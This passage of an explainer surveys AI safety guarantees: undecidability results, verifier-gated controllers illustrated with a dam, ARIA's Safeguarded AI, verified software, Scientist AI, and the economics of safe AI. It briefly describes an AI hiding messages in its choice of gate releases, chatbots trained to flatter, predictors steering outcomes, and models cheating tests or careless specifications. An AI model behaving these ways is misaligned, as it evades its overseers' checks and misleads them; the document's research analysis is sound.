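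Time limits do not remove the conflict either. For any limit of T steps, there is a program for which A must either abstain or work for almost T steps, even though a short proof shows that the program will still be running at the limit. With T = 10¹⁵ and a billion steps per second, A would need about 12 days to confirm something a person can prove in a few lines.

### Whether the unsolved problems matter

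A system that always abstains is perfectly accurate, and people would be right to trust it, but it is trivially safe, since it never answers anything. The value of an accurate system depends on how often it answers, which the theorem barely constrains. The theorem guarantees that the system will fail to solve some problems, but a system that abstained on one useful question in a million would keep almost all of its value.

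The problems in the proof also differ from the work people pay for. Many ordinary programs call an AI, for instance to draft replies to customers, but they don't use it to predict their own behaviour and then do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that as AI systems become more general, programs may come to refer to the AI that judges them.

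Someone who writes such a program is most likely trying to get past an AI that a firm uses to screen software. If the screener is accurate, it abstains, and the firm can refuse to run the program. The firm loses some time, but it had no reason to want the program. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect reasoner, but it does not show that an accurate one would be much less useful.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

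Other papers argue that nobody can verify a sufficiently capable AI. Most rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, if a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

The proof shows that such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Imagine an algorithm that could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. Someone who wanted to know whether a program M halts could then do the following:

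1. Write a new program that runs M in a closed simulation, where it cannot touch any real files, and deletes one real file if M halts.
2. Ask the algorithm whether the new program will ever delete a file.
3. Conclude that M halts if the answer is yes and that it runs forever if the answer is no.

The algorithm cannot exist because it would let us solve the halting problem. The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out checking whether the program's text contains an instruction to delete files, which is easy.

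*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) infers that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes that they "deny 100%-guarantees for security". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a related result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over every possible input is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, and NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once. The paper adds that this does not make every restricted system or every property hard to verify.

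*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a similar argument about computing time. Although one harmful response proves a system unsafe, proving that there are none may require checking nearly every possible input. A system with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations. Yao's conclusion is about the worst case, for systems flexible enough to respond in any way to a given set of inputs. A system with a simpler structure might still be easy to check.

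### From every program to a useful program

Rice's theorem implies that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is safe. It does not follow that no useful program can be checked, because each useful program may still have some method that works for it.

For any single program, either "always answer safe" or "always answer unsafe" is a correct method, and the difficulty is proving which. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example where nobody has proved which is correct. A program searches for an even number that would disprove Goldbach's conjecture, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays closed only if the conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved. But a developer who wants the safe to stay closed has no reason to write that program.

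Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but point out that developers can build provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. They conclude that a guarantee should come from a system's architecture rather than from checks on a finished model.

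A gatekeeper that decides which programs may run does not have to judge every program correctly either. Pérez-Acle writes its task as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where P is the set of safe programs, O contains those the gatekeeper must admit, and A contains those it does admit. If its users need only programs of a simple, recognisable form, a checkable set A may be easy to find. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works in roughly this way. It admits programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

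Such a gatekeeper will always reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a safe program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never issue that certificate, so it must reject the program even though the program never opens the safe. The program only has to be slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code. It is as useless to a customer as the program in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, which uses the same trick.

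Programs that cause such trouble seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 percent of them performed a forbidden action. Among the programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could establish, running each for 128 steps caught every violation. Useful programs are not random, though, so this is weak evidence of how often they would be hard to check.

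The reply that designers can choose their programs is weaker for neural networks. Developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, and nobody has arranged them to make a proof easy. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system is checkable in principle, because someone could try every case, but a model with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens has far too many to try. Any practical proof has to exploit some structure in the system, which designers may have to build in. Developers would also need a formal definition of the harm they want to exclude, which nobody has for most harms.

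Rice's theorem does not show that a safety guarantee is impossible. In objecting to Melo and colleagues' proposal, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. But a developer who runs a model on one kind of computer needs a guarantee only for that computer.

Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero, which means that a policy chosen at random from all possible policies would have zero probability of being safe. This matters less than it may seem to, because developers don't choose policies at random, and an option with measure zero can still be chosen deliberately, as 1/2 can be from the numbers between 0 and 1.

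### Systems that change themselves

A system may rewrite its own code after developers have verified it. Gumbau Mezquita considers self-modification rules that make at least some safe programs unsafe. Under these rules, no algorithm can predict for every program whether its next change will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have lasting certification only if it eventually stops changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general.

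The proof supports the first of these claims but not the conclusion. Suppose each program is meant to print a number and is safe if it prints any number other than 7. Each self-modification adds 1 to the number, so a program that prints 6 is safe now but will be unsafe after one modification. No algorithm can predict the effect of a modification for every program, because some programs calculate for a long time first and may never print anything. But we can prove that a program that starts by printing 8 will never print 7, even if it never stops modifying itself, because each modification increases the number.

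A capable AI would need a much harder proof. Its developers could require it to prove that each change is safe before making it, though they would lose any safe improvement whose proof was too long or too hard to find. This is a plausible drawback of verification, but Rice's theorem does not quantify it.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would have to be at least as expressive as the system it supervises, and so just as hard to verify. This argument does not apply to a supervisor that only checks proofs, which can confirm a proof about a program far more complicated than itself, as long as the proof can be produced, perhaps by the supervised AI.

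### Which results show a cost in ordinary use

The treasure game is the clearest evidence that safety can reduce capability in ordinary cases. It assumes only that some information is equally useful to both sides and that the AI cannot tell the sides apart, without requiring a self-referential program or perfection. Developers meet this problem whenever a toxicologist and a poisoner could send the same question. The loss in the game, a quarter of the treasure's value, depends on the game's payoffs, so nobody can use it to estimate the loss in a real model. Partial disclosure and checks on users can often reduce the loss, but the checks work only while they are harder for attackers to pass than for defenders.

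Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem mainly rules out perfection. A system can avoid every false claim and still answer almost every question that people care about. Rice's theorem likewise rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but developers don't need such a checker.

In ordinary use, a simple checker may still reject many useful programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with very small models of programs, one rule rejected any model that contained a forbidden action, even if the model could never reach it. The rule admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A rule that protected secrets by forbidding all publication admitted even fewer, 35.3 and 10.9 percent respectively. Rice's theorem does not explain these losses, because an exact check is possible for models this small. A more sophisticated checker could admit the safe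 programs that the simple rules reject, so how many useful programs a guarantee excludes depends partly on how much effort developers put into proving it.

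## Guarantees for systems that keep their knowledge

A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe will reject some useful work, but it doesn't remove any of the AI's knowledge. The AI could know everything about viruses, markets and people, as long as no proposal it made took effect without a proof that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call such designs guaranteed safe AI. Another design, Scientist AI, also keeps the system's knowledge, but the system is meant to have no goals.

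### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about a system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a controller never runs a pump above a certain speed. Whether the pump floods a cellar also depends on the pipes and the rain, so proving that it won't requires a model of them.

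The description doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can use probabilities where they know the odds, and otherwise specify a range of possibilities and require the proof to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using ranges for people, because a model that predicted people accurately would probably be too complicated for anyone to read. For example, a self-driving car's world model could let each pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the proof would have to cover every such movement.

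Developers usually train an AI to get as high a score as possible. A safety specification is different because a system can satisfy it completely, and optimizing further then gains nothing.

### A controller with a safe default

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. It knows the weather forecast and the price of electricity, and it tries to save water for the hours when electricity sells for the most. The engineers want a guarantee that the water will be at or below 100 centimetres on a gauge near the top of the dam at the end of every hour.

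Let h be the level at the start of an hour, w the rise from water flowing in, and u the fall from water the AI lets out. The world model is

h_next = h + w − u, where 0 ≤ w ≤ 5.

The specification is h ≤ 100. The safe default is to open the gates fully, which makes u equal to 6. Every hour, the system does the following:

1. The AI proposes a release u.
2. The verifier checks the worst case, h + 5 − u ≤ 100.
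3. If the inequality holds, the gates follow the proposal. Otherwise they open fully.

If the level is 97 and the AI proposes to release 3, the proposal passes, because the level cannot exceed 97 + 5 − 3 = 99. A proposal to release 1 fails, because the level could reach 101. The default then takes over and brings the level down to 96 or lower.

A certified release keeps the level at or below 100, because the verifier checked that it would. The default cannot raise the level, because it lets out 6 while at most 5 comes in. So if the level starts at or below 100, it stays there as long as the inflow never exceeds 5.

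The verifier does not examine the AI's internals, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, or one that is trying to cause a flood. But the guarantee covers only the water level on the gauge. The specification does not forbid opening the gates fully, even though that might wash away a campsite downstream.

Nora Ammann describes a general version of this arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier only has to prove that a simpler, more cautious controller could still recover over the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will be safe forever. A suitable fallback can be difficult to find. For example, a self-driving car cannot just switch off its controller on a motorway.

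### How caution can make the AI irrelevant

The engineers assumed that the inflow never raises the level by more than 5 centimetres an hour. If they trusted their records less, they might assume 7. The level could then rise by 1 centimetre an hour even with the gates fully open, so no level would be safe indefinitely. The verifier would reject every proposal, and the default would run all the time. However capable the AI was, it would have no effect on the dam, and even the default would no longer have a guarantee.

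A guarantee over a shorter period gives the AI back some freedom. Suppose the engineers require safety only for the next 24 hours. The AI could then hold back all the water for an hour and follow the default for the other 23 if h + 7 + 23 ≤ 100, so the level must be 70 or lower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limited periods like this, after which operators verify the system again or switch it to a safe mode. In the worst case, though, the day ends with the water at 100 and no way to prove that the next day will be safe.

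The engineers could instead keep the limit of 5 and admit that it may be wrong. If the world model fails with probability at most ε per step, a proof over n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε = 1/10,000, this bound is 99.8 percent for a day but only 42 percent for a year. The true probability may be much higher, because one very wet hour will not overfill a half-empty reservoir, but the proof does not establish this.

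Whether the AI is worth using depends on how often the verifier certifies its proposals. Suppose the dam earns 100 an hour when the AI's proposals take effect and 40 under the default. If the verifier certifies a share c of the proposals, the dam earns 40 + 60c on average. Human operators who earn 70 would do better if c is below one half. The guarantee might still be worth the lost income if the operators occasionally flood the valley.

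Better knowledge raises c. If an upstream gauge showed that the level would rise by at most 2 in the next hour, the AI could safely hold back all the water at any level up to 98, compared with 95 before. An accurate fact in the world model lets the AI do more under the same guarantee, whereas in guarantees based on ignorance, each new fact makes the system more useful but weakens the protection.

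### Whether anyone can model biology or society

A dam has simple physics, but Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, argues that nobody has models of bodies or societies complete enough to support proofs about them. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed but none that it would land safely on Mars. A proof would also need detailed data about the current state of the world, which is often impossible to collect.

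Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being complete. The claim that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. Dickson thinks predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann would only compare each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect a person.

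This is a good answer to the claim that only a complete model is good enough, but it has the same drawback as caution at the dam. Ammann accepts that the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She hopes to recover useful sequences by stocking antibodies against each threat and refusing only the sequences that no antibody can neutralise, but this is beyond current technology. The check also covers only one kind of harm, since a sequence could be dangerous without helping a virus enter a human cell.

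Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that the proof should leave biology out. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine prints nothing else. That is far easier to prove, but the board could still get the biology wrong, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval.

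Nobody offers a similar shortcut for society. Ammann thinks the method is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She thinks the same of chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She thinks it suits electricity grids, supply chains and other non-chaotic systems that scientists understand well.

Even in those systems, an AI could hide a message in its choice between acceptable solutions. Ammann proposes demanding a proof that the solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI a single bit of influence, as the provability oracle does. But few practical problems have only one acceptable solution. If the dam's AI can choose any release from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.1, it has up to 61 options and can send almost 6 bits an hour, or about 52,000 bits a year, to anyone who watches the gates.

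Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the more general criticism that a proof about a world model is not enough, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He develops software-testing tools and likes formal verification, but he would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong. He also points out that modern neural networks are much too large to verify.

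Ammann largely agrees about neural networks, but the method does not require anyone to verify them, as the dam example shows. On the world model, she replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. This method makes its assumptions explicit, so others can examine them and a monitoring program can compare them with incoming data.

Moving a problem is worthwhile if the new problem is easier. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, but a hydrologist with a century of records can say a lot about how fast a reservoir might fill. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Nobody knows the rules of an economy the way we know the rules of chess, so Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is much stronger for economies.

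A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when they argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann's post is open to this complaint. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to something fairly general, but when another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work they would cover, nobody gives an estimate. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee, which is less convincing because the dam's guarantee depends on the inflow staying within its limit, and a monitor can warn the operators when it doesn't.

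### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to test these ideas in practice. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* describes the goal as building a gatekeeper, an AI that uses scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

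The original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) had three parts. Some teams would build software for writing world models and checking proofs. A machine-learning team would adapt leading AI models to help write the world models and to train controllers that the software could verify. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

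Dalrymple wrote from the start that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. The machine-learning team was therefore supposed to produce a controller that beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience, at least in simulation. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He estimated that this would be attractive only if the approach made superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and, in the meantime, delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

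ARIA stopped selecting the machine-learning team in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now expected general models to soon acquire many of the skills the team was meant to develop, and thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million set aside for machine learning went to the software tools instead, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, has since replaced Dalrymple as its director.

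Dalrymple first wanted the tools mainly for controllers of physical systems, but they are now also meant to help people check software, computer hardware and groups of interacting AI agents. ARIA cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains.

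ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, an assumption ARIA considers "falsified". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI. Cybersecurity suits this aim because it is urgent and researchers can find out quickly whether their methods work.

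ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing a team, so the programme never tested whether a certified controller could beat the uncertified ones. The change of course is therefore not evidence that guaranteed controllers fail, but it does suggest that a gatekeeper has little strategic value if other developers release similar AI without one. A proof about a piece of software is still useful in that case, because it protects the software's owner whatever AI the attacker uses.

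### Verified software

It is also easier to prove things about software than about rivers or cells. People wrote the rules of each programming language, so a world model of a program can be close to complete. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because developers only need proofs about the programs they choose to run.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may pass between a network and the outside. Power grids and water systems increasingly use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. Suppose a water company requires that no message without a valid key ever reaches its pumps. A firewall that blocks every message meets this specification trivially, so the company also has to require that every message with a valid key gets through.

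Tests cannot establish either requirement because there are far too many possible messages to try. A proof can cover them all because it works from the program's rules, much as algebra can show that an equation holds for all numbers without checking each one.

There is good evidence that such proofs work in practice. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used formally verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system core. According to Ammann, these withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle has been the work of proving, which grows quickly with the size of the program. AI can now do much of that work, and a simple checker can confirm the result even if nobody trusts the AI.

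Much existing software is old and full of flaws. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to translate it into safer programming languages, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one. Someone still has to decide what "the same" means, because an exact copy would keep the old program's security flaws. The specification has to exclude those flaws while preserving everything the users rely on.

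Verification also avoids part of the dual-use problem in computer security. An AI that finds flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, but a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind is of little use to an attacker. Ammann's hope that verified software could end the contest between attackers and defenders seems too optimistic, since the proof would not stop someone from stealing a valid key or exploiting the hardware.

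As AI makes proofs easier to produce, errors in specifications matter more. ARIA hopes AI companies will use its tools in training, because a model can learn to cheat on a finite set of tests, but a proof that its code is correct must cover every case. However, a model could still learn to satisfy a careless specification with a useless program, like the firewall that blocks everything. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people audit specifications and the assumptions behind them.

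Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe. Others in the discussion of Ammann's post reply that better computer security would help contain AI systems and protect their weights from theft. This is probably the strongest argument for verified software as a safety measure, although such software supports other safeguards and does not replace them.

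### A system that predicts but has no goals

A gatekeeper is useful even if the AI behind it has bad goals. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to build a system with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, which develops theories to explain its observations and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions.

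In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to limit the system's goals and affordances but not its intelligence. The system could know as much about people as any chatbot, but its only action would be to give probabilities.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why the non-profit, which Bengio founded, doesn't just use a chatbot as the predictor. Developers train chatbots to please users, which in effect trains them to care about the consequences of what they say. This training can lead chatbots to flatter users and develop goals that nobody intended.

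LawZero announced a formal safety case for its design in July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The safety case itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a system that works in three stages:

1. The developers rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims about facts. If a brochure states that a pump never leaks, the system learns that the brochure makes this claim, not that the pump never leaks.
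2. They train a network called the Predictor to assign probabilities to statements about the world. It can answer a question directly, or average over possible explanations that another component, the Explainer, proposes.
3. A deployment layer releases the answer, withholds it, or first checks it against a guardrail.

For example, someone might ask whether a bridge will fail this winter, and the Explainer might suggest that its bolts are corroded. If the probability of corrosion is 20 percent, and the bridge fails with probability 30 percent if the bolts are corroded and 1 percent if they aren't, the answer is

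0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8 percent.

In the safety case, the Predictor counts as honest if its answers depend only on its data, its prior assumptions and the kinds of model it can represent, and not on the effects those answers would have. This matters when a prediction can affect its own outcome. Suppose customers believe the system's predictions about their bank. If it gives a 90 percent chance of failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it gives 5 percent, the bank survives. A developer who rewarded the system for published predictions that came true could teach it to steer events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Training on a fixed dataset does not reward this, because the system's answers cannot change the data. But such training doesn't settle which prediction an honest system should give the bank's customers, since either would look right afterwards.

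*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives two semi-formal arguments, one that the predictions are accurate and one that the outputs are safe to release. Both assume that the Predictor's probabilities are close to those an ideal reasoner would calculate from the same data. A network's probabilities can be close on average and still be badly wrong on rare questions. A network that errs on only one question in a million may still be unsafe if that question is whether a plan would disable the guardrail.

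In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. He also argues that it is unlikely to develop goals by accident, because predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of possible predictors. This argument is weak by itself, because training doesn't choose predictors at random and could favour a rare kind. The better argument is that nothing in the training rewards a predictor for influencing the world.

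Even an honest system with no goals can cause harm, because a poisoner can use its accurate answers about poisons. The deployment layer therefore has to withhold some answers, and it can refuse a toxicologist's harmless question just as a chatbot can.

### The objection that buyers want agents

Many buyers want an AI that does things for them, not one that only estimates probabilities. Hatfield-Dodds argues that AI that is only a tool is also unstable, because a short loop of code can turn it into an agent. Someone could ask the Predictor how likely each of 1,000 sales messages is to win a contract, send the one with the highest estimate, and repeat. The whole system then pursues a goal even though the Predictor has none, and the message it sends may be a lie.

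LawZero first replies that a predictor is valuable without being an agent. It could make forecasts, suggest scientific hypotheses, or check what other companies' agents are about to do. For buyers who still want an agent, LawZero would put the goal-seeking part in ordinary code that people can audit, and let the Predictor block dangerous actions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio goes further and says the same kind of mathematics can be used to train an agent with guarantees like the Predictor's.

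How useful such an agent is depends on how often the Predictor blocks it. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If the estimates are right, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has at most a 10 percent chance of causing harm (1,000/10,000). A stricter limit would lower that figure but block more actions.

A guardrail is most likely to block new kinds of action. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from past cases, puts the chance of harm at 1/(N + 2) after N harmless cases. A guardrail that used this rule would need 9,998 harmless cases before its estimate fell to 1 in 10,000 and it allowed an action. A Predictor that understands causes could need far fewer, just as a chemist can predict that salt will dissolve without running thousands of trials. As in the dam example, better knowledge lets the system do more at the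 same level of safety.

### Actions, outputs and goals

The designs exclude different things, and each can become useless in its own way:

| Design | What it excludes | What the guarantee depends on | How it can become useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with a verifier | Actions that the verifier cannot certify | The world model and the specification | The default does nearly all the work |
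| Verified software | Programs without a valid proof | The specification and the hardware | The specification is too weak, or the proofs cost too much |
| Scientist AI | Goals | How close the Predictor comes to the ideal probabilities | The deployment layer withholds too much, or buyers need an agent |

The first two designs can work even if the AI is hostile, because a separate program checks its output. But they need a formal specification, and most requests people make of an AI don't have one. Scientist AI could estimate whether a new tax will raise unemployment, but no checker can prove that estimate is correct, so users have to trust the Predictor itself.

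Designers could also combine these approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an earlier version of Bengio's proposal as a way to learn world models from data. A verifier could then certify actions in systems too complicated for engineers to describe by hand, though the certificate would only be as reliable as the learned model.

Someone who stole the dam's AI could run it without its verifier, and someone who stole the Predictor could put it in a loop with no guardrail. Verified software does not have this weakness. If someone steals the AI that wrote a firewall, the proof about the firewall still holds.

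## What a safer but weaker system is worth in competition

Verifiers, guardrails and data filters use some of their owner's resources, and a rival can do without them. A safe system can therefore do valuable work without making the world much safer, because other people keep using unsafe systems.

### Why a safe system may have to be nearly as good

Arbital's test for a limited AI is whether it would do much to prevent a catastrophe. One reply is that a safe AI must also be competitive, meaning that it can acquire resources, produce goods and influence politics nearly as effectively as any unsafe system built with the same technology. A safe AI that could do everything an unsafe one can but cost ten times as much to run would clearly be useful, yet only very good coordination would stop people from deploying the cheaper one.

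How much inefficiency is tolerable depends on how fast AI improves. A project that got far ahead of everyone else within weeks might finish the important work with an inefficient safe system before anyone caught up. If progress is gradual and many developers stay close together, a much smaller inefficiency could stop people from using safe systems. Sudden progress may therefore be the optimistic assumption about how much inefficiency is tolerable, though people often treat it as the cautious one because safety methods would then have to work on a far more capable AI.

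Safe systems will probably always be at some disadvantage. *There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, a forum post, proposes that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some unsafe agent achieves more of it. A simple inequality supports this. Let A be the set of all plans, S the set of safe ones, and X(a) how much of the goal plan a achieves. Then

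max X(a) over A ≥ max X(a) over S,

because every safe plan is also in A. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. An operator who rejects every design that people can't check will lose some good ones, and a less careful rival can build them.

However, the inequality holds even if the gap is tiny. A safe system that is 0.1 percent slower than the unsafe one should have little trouble finding users, while one that costs ten times as much will probably struggle. As with safety training, the size of the gap probably depends a lot on the method.

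### Who pays for the harm

Suppose a task is worth 50 to a firm. An unsafe AI does it at a cost of 1 but causes expected harm h to other people. A safe AI does it at a cost of 10 and harms nobody. The firm gains 49 with the unsafe AI and 40 with the safe one. Society gains 49 − h with the unsafe AI and 40 with the safe one, so it does better with the safe AI when h exceeds 9. A firm that doesn't have to pay for the harm prefers the unsafe AI however large h is.

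The safe AI would be worth 40 per task if there were no alternative, but it is worth nothing if the firm ignores it. Some firms might pay the extra 9 on principle. This would reduce the harm in proportion to their number if the harms are small and separate, but by less if a single catastrophe would harm everyone. If 100 firms each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If half of them switch to the safe AI, the chance is still 39 percent.

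Liability law can change the firm's choice by making it pay for the harm it causes. The firm then gains 49 − h from the unsafe AI, just as society does, and chooses the safe one when h exceeds 9. But a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose the unsafe AI has a 1 in 500 chance of causing harm of 10,000, so that h is 20. A firm with assets of 2,000 expects to pay only 2,000/500 = 4. The unsafe AI then costs the firm 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 10 for the safe one, so the firm still chooses the unsafe AI. Liability also does little about a catastrophe that would leave no court to award damages.

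Compulsory insurance could close this gap if the insurer can cover the full harm. The premium for the unsafe AI would be 20, which brings its total cost to 21. But the insurer has to know which AI each firm uses. If half the firms use each AI and the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average of 10. The safe AI then costs 20 and the unsafe one 11, so firms switch to the unsafe one. The premium rises to 20 as they do, but each firm still saves 9 by using the unsafe AI. A safety guarantee that the insurer can check fixes this by letting it charge only the firms that use the unsafe AI.

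Regulators can instead ban the unsafe AI, which works even against firms that could never pay for the damage. But they need a rough idea of h, because if h is 3, the ban costs the firm 9 per task to prevent a harm of 3. They also have to enforce the ban. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than 90 to outweigh the 9 a firm saves per violation. A ban in one country also leaves firms elsewhere free to use the unsafe AI and undercut those that obey.

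### When developers spend safety gains on performance

If researchers could make the safe AI as cheap as the unsafe one, even a firm that ignored harm to others would have no reason to prefer the unsafe one. But developers may use a safety breakthrough to build more powerful systems instead. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues study this possibility in their safety-performance model, in which each level of safety has a highest available performance and developers choose among these combinations.

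Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version of the model, introduces it with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster, which usually cancels only part of the helmet's benefit, but competition between AI developers can cancel all the benefit of a new alignment method.

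A simplified race shows how. Two developers compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner deploys its system, which causes a disaster with probability cp, where p is the system's performance and c is the risk per unit of performance. A disaster destroys the prize. If the prize is worth 1, the first developer's expected payoff is

[p₁/(p₁ + p₂)] × (1 − cp₁).

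Higher performance makes the developer more likely to win but also more likely to lose the prize in a disaster. To find the best choice, set the derivative with respect to p₁ to zero. Both developers face the same problem, so p₁ = p₂ = p, and the condition becomes

2(1 − 2cp) = 1 − cp, so cp = 1/3.

The developers accept a 1/3 risk of disaster whatever the value of c. If c is 1/60, both choose a performance of 20. Suppose a safety breakthrough halves c to 1/120. They could stay at 20 and face a risk of only 1/6, but each can gain by moving ahead of the other, so they both end up at 40, where the risk is again 1/3.

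The result changes when developers reach a performance boundary, beyond which improvement is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the boundary is 50 and c falls to 1/240. Both developers want a performance of 80 but must stop at 50, so the risk is 50/240, or about 21 percent. Any further fall in c now makes the system safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when developers care little about safety, because such developers are probably at the boundary already. If developers care somewhat about safety, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help.

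Liability works better than a safety breakthrough in this race. If the winner has to pay damages equal to the value of the prize after a disaster, the same calculation gives a risk of 1/6 instead of 1/3. The breakthrough lets developers get more performance at the same risk, but having to pay damages gives them a reason to take less risk.

The simplified race probably exaggerates how much of the benefit disappears, because added risk is the only downside of higher performance for the developers. If they also had to pay for more computers, they would use only part of the safety gain to raise performance, and the risk would fall. Under some assumptions, total risk in Trager's model can also rise after a safety improvement, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps developers push the performance boundary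 outwards, which would lead to some further risk compensation.

### How developers choose safety measures

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, often works with a different model, in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two ways to make such a developer's AI safer. Researchers can find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can get the developer to give up more usefulness.

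The disagreement with the safety-performance model is about what developers hold constant. Once better techniques are available, a developer that always gives up 10 percent of its AI's usefulness will have a safer AI, while one that always accepts a 10 percent risk will have a more powerful AI.

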